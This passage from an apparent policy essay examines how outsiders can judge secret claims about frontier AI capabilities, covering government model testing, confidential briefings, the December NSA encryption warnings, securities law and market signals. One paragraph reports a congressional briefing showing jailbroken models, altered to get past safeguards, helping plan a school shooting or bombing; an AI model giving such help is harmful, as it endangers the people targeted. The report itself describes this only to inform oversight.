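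The order of testing also affects what the public learns before a model is released. If the American review takes the full 30 days and the developer releases the model soon afterwards, the British would have little or no time to test it first. Their government is the one that still publishes results, so its findings would come out when the model was already on sale, too late to influence the decision to release it.

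It is unclear whether the companies agreed to the request. UK AISI published its Astra findings four days after Politico's report, but they concerned a version that predates the model's release on 3 September, so they don't show what happened to later models. None of the six posts UK AISI added between publishing those findings and 26 October gives results for a new American model. But a one-month gap is too short to show that the request had any effect, because UK AISI doesn't publish such results every month.

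### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission powers that American and British testers lack. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information isn't enough to show whether the developer is obeying the law. It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate large-scale risks, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the work.

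A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. A developer can withdraw from voluntary testing without risking such a fine.

The Commission's powers have gaps where secrecy is greatest. The Act covers models that a developer puts on the EU market. It exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and generally exempts research before release. The Commission might therefore struggle to examine a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories, or one that an American intelligence agency keeps to itself. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds, and the Act protects trade secrets.

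The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, and it is unclear whether it has evaluated any model under Article 92 since then. The power may have some effect even if the Commission hasn't used it, because developers have a reason to answer informal questions when they know the Commission can require an answer.

### The state's own interests

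A government's interests can affect its judgement as much as money can affect an auditor's. The June order that sets up the tests also commits the United States to "global AI dominance", so the government is promoting the industry whose products it is examining. It is also a major customer. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies proposing safety measures in August in the hope of keeping their federal contracts.

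The government can also come into conflict with a developer. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". The NSA, whose director decides which models the June order covers, is part of the same department. If the NSA labeled an Anthropic model unusually dangerous, outsiders couldn't tell whether the decision was based on test results or on the dispute.

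Intelligence agencies also have their own interests. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so if a model finds a flaw that the agency is already exploiting, the agency may prefer that nobody hears about the model's success. Someone promoting American models wants to advertise their strengths, while an intelligence agency may want to hide them. Without published results, the public can't correct for either bias.

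State testers also depend on developers' goodwill. In August OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations to test Astra, but the system is voluntary, so the company can change its mind. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That may be good policy, and CAISI plainly needs the money, but it means that a company the centre tests is lobbying to increase the centre's budget.

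Secret standards also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in them. UK AISI has shown that a model's score on hacking tasks can rise substantially when it can use more tokens. Suppose the NSA's classified test stops each attempt at 10 million tokens, a tenth of what Mythos Preview had in the British test. The NSA might then place a dangerous model below its threshold, and outside experts who would spot the error immediately would never see the test. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

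Secrecy can also favour large companies, because small developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big firms.

Governments have a good reason to hide the test questions, but much less reason to hide other details of their tests. They could publish which abilities they test, how many attempts and tokens a model is allowed, and whether people attempt the same tasks. UK AISI disclosed most of this for Mythos Preview without giving attackers any obvious help. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles, share the data and set national standards.

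So far the administration has given the security services more responsibility for the subject. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is building a system for developers to report incidents. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The force didn't discuss any new rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

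Tests by allied governments can offset some of one government's bias. In December 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, and the report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) has separate sections on each institute's hacking tests. In July 2026 the institutes jointly concluded that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. An American agency would have welcomed that result whether or not it was sound, so the British contribution makes it more believable. But Britain is also wary of Chinese technology and wants good relations with American developers, so confirmation from a country with less interest in the answer would be more reassuring.

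Testing by a second government is most useful when that government gets access to the model independently, uses its own tests and can publish without the first government's permission. The White House's request in September threatened independent access. Britain and the United States could also miss the same problems, because their testers read the same research and have often worked together.

Inspectors general are the other main safeguard. They audit American government departments from the inside and report to Congress, and they can hold the necessary clearances. An inspector general could check whether the NSA applied the same threshold to every company, or whether anyone in the White House altered CAISI's findings, and could publish a summary with the secrets removed. But in all three departments that lead the June order's tests, the law allows the secretary to stop an inspector general's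 audit on national security grounds, although Congress must then be notified. Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them, so their successors know they might lose their jobs over an unwelcome report.

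## Confidential briefings and what reaches the public

When a government keeps its test results secret, outsiders mostly learn about them from people who attended confidential briefings, which may be classified or just closed to the public. A legislator who comes out looking worried may have seen strong evidence or just a good presentation, and secrecy rules often prevent the legislator from saying which.

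### What happens in the room

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on what their new models meant for cybersecurity. Anews, citing Axios, reported that the companies held separate classified sessions on the same day, which were among their first briefings to lawmakers on such threats. Anthropic was then withholding Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. An unnamed committee aide praised the companies' "proactive engagement" and said the discussions had covered critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models, but the aide's published remarks include no test results.

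Whoever arranges a briefing chooses the audience, and the presenter usually chooses the evidence. Members of Congress can receive classified information because of their office, but their staff need security clearances. Few people with a clearance can also judge a claim about a model's hacking ability. If a company shows three successful attempts and leaves out 37 failures, listeners who don't ask for the total may not learn how often the model failed.

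People at a briefing can assess a claim much better if they can bring their own expert, read the raw logs and come back a week later with questions. If they have to leave their notes in the room and can't consult anyone outside it, they have to judge the claim during the meeting. It isn't clear from Axios's account which of these things the committee's staff could do.

The separate sessions let each company discuss its secrets without a competitor listening, but also left no competitor there to object. The staff could at least compare the two accounts afterwards.

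People in a briefing have tested a claim only if they could have found out that it was false. If a company tells them on a slide that its model broke into a network in three of ten attempts, they have only heard the claim. They would have tested it if they had picked the network beforehand and watched all ten attempts.

A live demonstration gives officials some evidence of what a model can do. The week of the classified sessions, committee members also attended a briefing on jailbroken models, which people have altered to get past their safeguards. The presenters showed how such models could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. "These models are very powerful," Representative August Pfluger said afterwards. He had good evidence that the models would answer dangerous questions, because he saw the answers appear, but most members of Congress couldn't judge by reading the advice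 whether it would have worked.

### A published attack and a rumour about another

The encryption warnings of December 2026 concerned two sets of findings that outsiders easily confused. Anthropic published one set on 30 November. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported the other set to the US government and kept it secret.

The published findings were about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, seem to be extremely hard even for a quantum computer. A large quantum computer could break RSA and most other public-key encryption now in use, so the US standards institute NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of these, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes the schemes more efficient.

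Unreleased Claude models found a way for a quantum computer to exploit that pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(c·log n), where *n* is the size of each structured component and *c* is a constant when the number of components is fixed. With base-2 logarithms, this equals 2^(c·(log n)²). Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the exponent from 64*c* to 81*c*, or by about 27%, whereas it would double the exponent of an attack that takes 2^(c·n) steps. Larger components therefore add much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

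The attack is useless at the sizes people use. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Stronger versions of the standards also add components but keep *n* at 256, so the improvement doesn't apply to the way they grow. But the group expected somebody to improve the attack soon. Anthropic called the result "a limited signal" that someone might find weaknesses in structured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic said its other three papers had increased its confidence in unstructured lattices.

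Anthropic shared the mathematics with several members of CIRG on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes a panel of 21 researchers from institutions including MIT and Stanford. Those who had the drafts could follow the argument, estimate how much computation the attack would need, and publish their own conclusions on the same day as the papers. The confidential briefing let its audience test the claim, and publication then let everyone else test it too.

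The secrecy before publication still did some harm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 24 November that he had heard "many, many rumors" about an easy way to factor large numbers. Such a method would all but break RSA. He didn't know how much to believe them, and has since struck out the comment. On 28 November an app developer posted a rumour that a lab had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard this from a few people. Aaronson had written on 27 November that a coming theoretical breakthrough would not endanger systems in use, but his reassurance spread less widely.

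The next day an Anthropic security engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to CIRG's new website. People took this as a hint, and he had to explain that it wasn't an announcement. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received an advance copy, told the public that Bitcoin and Ethereum were safe from the result. He later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me". Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the labs' silence "a clown show". A one-sentence statement from Anthropic that the coming papers didn't concern RSA would have prevented some of the confusion and given attackers almost no useful information.

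### Two statements on one day

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said frontier companies had told the government about new findings that weaken "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA called these findings, combined with existing concerns about quantum computers, "a significant threat".

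The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a calmer joint statement. They had consulted the companies and concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They still urged industry to upgrade quickly.

ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reported that American agencies disagreed. But it also quoted Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam, who thought the statements were "answering different questions". The joint statement concerned what attackers can do now, while the NSA was worried about adversaries who record encrypted traffic today and store it until they can read it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls this strategy "Harvest Now Decrypt Later".

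Both statements could be true. Suppose a ministry needs four years to replace its encryption, and its messages must stay secret for 20 years. A message sent just before the change would have to stay secret until year 24. If a practical attack arrives in year 15, adversaries could read that message nine years too early, even though no such attack existed on the day of the warning. A shop that only needs to protect today's card payments for a few years could safely wait longer.

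Povolny's reading fits the texts well. The NSA addressed its warning to operators of national security systems and said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information. Exabeam sells security products, so he has some interest in people acting on both statements, but that doesn't make his reading less plausible.

The joint statement denies a threat that is both "immediate and widespread", which does not rule out an immediate threat to a few important targets. Suppose a method once needed 2¹¹² steps to recover a key, and a computer can do 10¹⁸ steps a second. The work would take about 165 million years. A discovery that cut it to 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still leave about 40,000 years of work, but one that cut it to 2⁸⁰ would leave only two weeks. Nobody would use a supercomputer for two weeks to read an ordinary person's email, so the second discovery might not count as a widespread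 threat, though it would alarm a foreign ministry. There is no evidence that the secret findings are that strong, but the public statements don't give the figures that would rule it out.

There were other possible explanations for the NSA's urgency. Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for national security systems had to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January. A warning a month before that deadline would have made sense even if no AI system had discovered anything.

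### What the people who were briefed could add

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance in a joint statement that Wednesday. According to Arab News, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and called it "a big deal". He added that he couldn't give all the details yet.

Prince's remark is useful evidence that a briefing took place and that it impressed him. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Cloudflare also moved its target for completing the change to 2027. That is more persuasive than a post because it costs money. Prince couldn't tell the public which method was weaker or by how much, or whether anyone at Cloudflare had checked the mathematics. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), relaying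 press reports, said that the briefed companies, including Cloudflare, had asked the government for more detail. If so, they had probably heard enough to be worried but not enough to test the claim. They might have learned more from a private challenge test with freshly made keys.

When eight companies say a confidential briefing convinced them, they may all be relying on one source. Suppose a briefing would convince a company 90% of the time if the claim were true, and 60% of the time if it were false but well presented. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 60% after one company is convinced. If eight companies were convinced, the figure would rise to 96% if each had checked independently with the same error rates, but it would stay at 60% if all eight had heard the same presentation and reacted to it in the same way.

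The companies' joint statement is weaker evidence still, because it endorsed only the advice to migrate. Governments and security experts had given that advice for years because of quantum computers, so a company could sign without believing that the new discoveries mattered much. The European Commission's statement that it shared the NSA's concerns is similarly weak evidence. The British government said there was "no imminent risk" to everyday encryption, but it is unclear how much of the undisclosed evidence it or the Commission had seen.

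Outsiders could still learn something by reading the official texts closely. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out on 2 December that the NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural and left the lattice standards in its guidance unchanged. It would have been odd for the agency to send everyone to those standards if it had been worried about Anthropic's lattice attack, which concerned them, and this suggested that the warning was about something else. The guidance also allowed larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. This is evidence against a complete break of RSA, but only modest evidence, because the NSA might have kept familiar advice to avoid revealing what it knew.

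### What the labs have confirmed

The New York Times and the Financial Times then reported that the NSA had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research before it issued its warning. According to Cornelißen's summary, the agency wanted a small, separate team to do any further work in close contact with it. The NSA had itself spent months using AI to examine encryption standards, and kept the results secret. By 4 December neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. Sabah cited unnamed sources who said 2,048-bit RSA was in no urgent danger.

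The Associated Press's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (2026) reported on 5 December that unreleased models from both companies had separately found flaws in some of the mathematics behind online encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that the government's 2 December announcement referred to these findings, and that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers. ITPro had therefore been wrong to describe the government's advice as a response to those papers.

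The companies also said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are probably in public-key systems such as RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, because the companies recommend the NIST standards as the remedy and those standards replace such systems. The companies named neither, and they didn't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The public also doesn't know how much easier an attack has become, whether it needs a quantum computer, how much the researchers helped the models, or whether cryptographers outside the companies and the government have checked the work.

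Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, which makes their concern more believable. The statement doesn't mention a request to pause, but it seems to answer the NSA by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

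Reports of weaknesses from two labs are better evidence than a report from one, provided the labs didn't learn from each other. But they support only the narrow claim that unreleased models can help researchers find new weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The three agencies went further in their joint statement and placed the findings within "the most significant and rapid technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution". The disclosed evidence about encryption could not justify so broad a description.

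### From finding flaws to breaking in

A claim can also become stronger as people repeat it outside a confidential briefing. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Later that month, an anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which NDTV carried. The official said that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on a test through Project Glasswing, and that the model had found certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official added that this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time.

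Both accounts give a timescale of hours, but they differ on what the model did in that time. Finding a vulnerability falls short of breaking in, because other defences may remain and attackers often have to combine several software flaws before they control a system. The official also spoke of "certain vulnerabilities", without indicating how many systems the model examined, whereas Warner said "almost all".

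It is unclear why the accounts differ. Rudd may have told Warner that the model broke in, or Warner may have shortened a more careful explanation. The official could also be playing down an embarrassing result, and didn't deny that the model broke into something later. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The official's version seems more likely accurate because it separates two steps that people often confuse, but an anonymous correction of a second-hand remark is poor evidence either way.

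Even Warner's version would leave out most of what an evaluator needs to know, such as whether testers gave the model the systems' source code or a password, or started it inside the network. Any of these would make the task much easier than an attack from outside. That June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good", whereas someone who had heard only Warner would have thought no other model came close. The signatories had a reason to say this, because they were asking the government to lift restrictions on the models, but many of them used other models for the same work and could compare.

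### What the public version of the Iraq estimate lost

The best-documented example of this problem comes from before the Iraq war. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted a public version. The CIA released an unclassified paper on 4 October, a week before Congress authorised the use of force.

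In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the classified estimate of Iraq's weapons with the public paper and found that the public version was much more confident. Its main conclusions omitted phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", so opinions read like facts. It also left out the agencies' admission in the classified estimate that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile.

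The public paper also obscured or omitted dissents. The Energy Department, whose specialists knew most about enriching uranium, thought that aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for that purpose. Readers of the public paper learned only that "some" specialists believed the tubes were meant for conventional weapons, not that these included the government's leading experts. The Air Force, which knew about drones, disputed that Iraq was developing them mainly to spread chemical or biological agents, but the public paper left out its objection.

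After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. The classified estimate was itself badly wrong, so restoring every caveat wouldn't have made its conclusions true. But readers would have known that the agencies were less certain than they sounded, and that the experts on two of the main pieces of evidence disagreed with the conclusion.

Access to the secret version helped less than it should have. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past its five-page summary. Graham had read the estimate and voted against the war, but he couldn't publicly cite the classified parts that had made him doubtful. Legislators offered a briefing on a secret AI system may also not read past the summary. They will hear the company's main conclusion but could miss the number of failed attempts, which may appear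 only deep in the full report.

### Rules for a better briefing

The organisers could prevent some of these failures without publishing anything dangerous. They could record each dissent in writing next to the conclusion it disputes, with the dissenter's field of expertise and reasons. The dissenters should also approve the sentence that describes their view in any public version. If they were the specialists who knew the subject best, they would rarely approve "Some specialists disagree".

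An opposing expert should see the evidence before the briefing, attend it, and have the right to request a particular test. CIRG's members had two weeks with Anthropic's lattice papers, which is far more useful than a two-hour slide presentation. For the undisclosed weaknesses, a cleared academic cryptographer could estimate the cost of an attack without using the labs' figures. A rival company's specialist might be even more motivated to find a mistake, but would learn the secret. Few people have both the expertise and a clearance, and some will hesitate to offend the agency that granted it. The organisers would therefore need several experts, including at least one the claimant didn't choose.

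Everyone at a briefing should agree on a public summary before it ends. For the Mythos test, the summary might have read (the numbers are invented): "Given the source code of 20 systems, the model found flaws in 17 within six hours. Testers confirmed that three of these allowed entry. Nobody tested whether the model could get in without the source code." Warner could have quoted this without naming any system. The summary should also record who has checked the result and what remains secret.

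Agreed wording tends to become vague because each party removes whatever it dislikes. "Immediate and widespread" could easily have come from such a negotiation. Dissenters should therefore be able to add their own sentence, and the summary should give numbers wherever they are safe to publish. The summary must also come out with the first warning. Three days after the NSA's statement, OpenAI and Anthropic clarified which discoveries the government had meant, but share and cryptocurrency prices had already moved.

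The organisers of a briefing should set a declassification date at the start and require anyone who wants a delay to justify it in writing. The claimant can publish a hash of the evidence on the day of the briefing, so that nobody can improve it unnoticed before release. The date is hard to choose when the evidence is an attack on encryption, because messages that an adversary has already recorded stay vulnerable after everyone has moved to new methods. The labs could therefore name the affected method first, release the estimated cost of an attack later, and publish the attack itself last.

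Disclosure also has to come in time for the decision that depends on the claim. The White House released the main conclusions of the Iraq estimate, including the State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme, in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

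## What investors and the public can infer from outside

People without access to confidential briefings can still watch what a company tells its shareholders, how its share price moves, how much electricity it uses and who resigns. In early 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, used share prices to work out which material went into the hydrogen bomb. Colleagues with the right clearance wouldn't tell him, so he looked up the firms that produced the likely materials. He found that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen from two or three dollars to about $13 within months. He correctly guessed lithium, and RAND withdrew his paper.

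Alchian's method worked because the bomb makers needed something unusual from a small firm with few other customers. AI developers buy chips, power and buildings from suppliers that sell the same things to the whole industry, so a rise in a supplier's share price isn't evidence of a secret at any one laboratory.

### What the law makes of a capability claim

American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be, so even a small chance that a secret system will multiply a company's profits could be material. However, courts usually don't hold companies liable for vague boasts, because no reasonable investor relies on them. "Our model is superintelligent" might count as such a boast. A claim that the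 model found exploitable flaws in 80 of 100 programs without human help is specific enough to be false, so a company takes a much bigger risk by inventing it.

The risk also depends on where the company makes the claim. Under Rule 10b-5, the general anti-fraud rule, investors who sue must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. Buyers in a share offering don't have to show either to sue the company over a material error in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus. A capability claim in a prospectus is therefore better evidence than the same claim in an interview.

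The law is less helpful when a company says nothing. Under Rule 10b-5, a company can generally keep a system secret unless its silence makes something else it has said misleading.

Companies must also limit what they say around a share offering. They may not offer shares before filing a registration statement. Until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declares that statement effective, they may make written offers only in documents that meet its rules. The SEC can treat unusual publicity as an illegal offer and delay the sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. Companies may still release ordinary business news, but lawyers tend to advise against surprise announcements.

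The SEC has punished false AI claims, mostly by small firms. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes the SEC's August case against GenesisAI, a start-up that promoted a marketplace for AI models. The SEC alleged that the marketplace "was never commercially viable" and that the firm's customer waitlist did not exist. The former chief executive agreed to hand over $50,000 plus interest and pay a $50,000 penalty. Perera's *SEC, AI Startup Settle Action Over $5.3M Offering* (2026) reports that the firm had raised more than $5.3 million, so the penalty was about 1% of that.

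The SEC can bring such a case without measuring how capable a frontier model is, because it only has to show that a product or a customer list wasn't what the company described. The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said on 30 October that the agency was monitoring AI companies' disclosures. In *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026), the law firm Gesmer Updegrove says it thinks the next cases could concern the industry's financing more than its technology.

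Shareholders can sue too. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) describes a June 2025 suit that accuses Tempus, a medical AI company, of overstating its AI capabilities. Such suits can force a company to hand over internal test results, but usually only after a judge has refused to dismiss the case.

### The Riemann proof and Anthropic's shares

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on Wednesday 18 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Including a private placement, the company raised more than $107 billion, a record. Levent Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Friday.

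In passages quoted by Freedom Bunker (2026), Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and wrote that the proof had come together late on the Sunday before the listing. He then messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, beginning "Hypothetically, if I were to have ...", and eventually asked whether he could announce the proof. He wrote that "there was a constraint to respect", that he alone was responsible for feeling unable to wait any longer, and that the cynical view of the timing was false.

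He didn't say what the constraint was. *Einen Tag nach Börsengang*, on the German newspaper site inSüdthüringen, interpreted his remarks as suggesting that he had waited to avoid influencing the company's valuation. The rules on share offerings would be an obvious reason, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have confirmed this.

His account is plausible. A company that wanted to use the proof to sell its shares at a higher price would have announced it before Wednesday. But nobody outside had checked the proof by then, and if it had turned out to be wrong after the sale, buyers could have sued. If the proof was good news, people who bought at $83 lost nothing by not knowing about it, and Anthropic's seven founders, who sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, would have sold too early. Still, the account comes from an employee, and outsiders haven't seen the messages.

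Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports that the shares closed down 8.5% on the day of the announcement, and the company lost about $109 billion in value. Anyone who judged the proof by the share price would have concluded that it was wrong, but the Lean organisations endorsed it the next day. Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut* gives other explanations for the fall. AI shares were falling generally, the opening price may have been too high, and some current and former employees could immediately sell around 300 million shares. Several AI employees in San Francisco said they had largely ignored the fall because they were preoccupied with the proof.

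A share price combines too many beliefs for anyone to extract one of them. Suppose some investors think a company's ordinary business is worth $1 trillion, and that the company would be worth $5 trillion if it secretly had a superintelligent system. If they give that a 10% chance, they would value the company at $1.4 trillion. Investors who give it no chance, but think the ordinary business is worth $1.4 trillion, would value the company at the same amount.

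Estimates of the value of Anthropic's ordinary business varied by more than that. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers thought a valuation of up to $2 trillion was fair in early October. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and lowered it again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. They learned nothing new about what Claude could do from either event.

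Some buyers, such as index funds, buy Anthropic's shares without forming an opinion about Claude. A research firm quoted in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) estimated that funds tracking an index would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. The shares rose by about 7% on 30 November, the day Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a major index was adding the company that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

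Betting markets cover a narrower question, and the odds depend on its exact wording. On the day of the announcement, the betting site Polymarket showed a 26% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be "officially declared solved" by the end of 2026. Even someone certain that the proof was correct could have bet against an official declaration within six weeks, because the Clay Institute's rules normally require a wait of at least two years. Freedom Bunker took the odds to mean that bettors weren't convinced by the proof, but they could also have reflected the short deadline.

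### What moved after the encryption warnings

Prices moved much further after the NSA's encryption warning of 2 December. The next day bitcoin fell from more than $59,000 to about $51,000, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*. Shares in Cloudflare, which sells internet security, rose 12.5%. allAfrica's *Bitcoin Slides Toward $50,000 As Encryption Fears Drive Investors* (2026) reports that shares in three other American security companies rose about 14%. Quantum CTek, a Chinese quantum technology company, rose more than 10%, even though the company had warned that commercial uses of quantum computing were still at an early stage.

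These moves show that many traders believed the warning mattered to prices, but not that they had checked it. They had only the public statements, which didn't name the affected method. If people with inside knowledge had been trading on it, prices should have moved before the warning. Bitcoin did fall 23% in November, as ETV Bharat's *Cryptocurrencies Tumble As Bitcoin Falls Below $52,000* (2026) reports, but other factors could explain the drop. 1news.az's *Crypto market value falls below $2 trillion for first time since 2024* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists expectations of higher interest rates, a record theft from the exchange Binance and a shift of money into AI shares.

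Forced selling also caused part of the fall in December. A trader who puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price drops 10%. The exchange then sells the coins to recover the loan, which pushes the price down further and causes other traders to lose their stakes too. The Straits Times' *Bitcoin hits two-year low as AI, quantum concerns rattle crypto* reports more than $2.77 billion in lost bets over 12 hours of this sell-off.

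Even at face value, bitcoin's 14% fall didn't mean that traders expected a break. If a break would make bitcoin worthless, a rise of 14 percentage points in the probability of one would justify the fall. The rise in security companies' shares is even weaker evidence. The government and eight technology companies had told customers to upgrade, so customers were likely to spend more whether or not the secret findings were important. Head Topics' *Bitcoin falls to two-year low* notes that Matthew Prince, the Cloudflare chief executive who called the findings "a big deal", had something to gain from the alarm.

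Bitcoin provides one sign that comes closer to a test. Some old coins have publicly visible public keys, and anyone who worked out the matching private keys could spend the coins. On 3 December, several wallets that had been inactive for nearly two decades began moving millions of dollars' worth of bitcoin, according to The Straits Times. The owners were probably protecting their money, but the public ledger shows only that a signature was valid, not who made it. Thousands of abandoned wallets emptying at once would be strong evidence that someone had broken the cryptography, but the absence of such an event is only weak evidence that no one has. A laboratory or an intelligence service with such a method would have little reason to reveal it by stealing coins.

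### The contract with an expert panel

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a contract that required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to terms published on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). A great deal of money depended on the verdict, because Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel verified AGI, although OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

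OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute that declaration. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could previously decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early.

The panel would have needed a definition, and the known ones were poor. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI's charter described AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". The Information reported that a 2023 agreement instead required systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. A popular product of ordinary ability could earn that much, while a superintelligent system kept in the laboratory might earn nothing. OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the contractual definition hadn't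 changed, but it is unclear whether it still included the profit test.

These terms no longer apply. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention the panel, but Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that it no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also conclude that the AGI clause is gone. OpenAI therefore has one less financial reason to declare AGI too early, but the public lost a chance to see independent experts test such a declaration while both companies watched closely. No similar contract seems to have replaced it.

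### Signs that are hard to hide

Large data centres are visible from space and need huge grid connections or their own power stations. But a site's electricity use doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. If a company moved a fifth of its chips from serving customers to a secret project, electricity use would barely change. A company may also build a new data centre just because it expects more customers.

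Electricity is more useful for ruling claims out than for confirming them. Suppose a government said that it had a million AI researchers running at once, each needing one processor and 1.5 kilowatts including cooling (the numbers are invented). They would draw 1,500 megawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. If the government's known sites could supply only 50 megawatts, it would have to explain how its system was 30 times as efficient, or where the other sites were.

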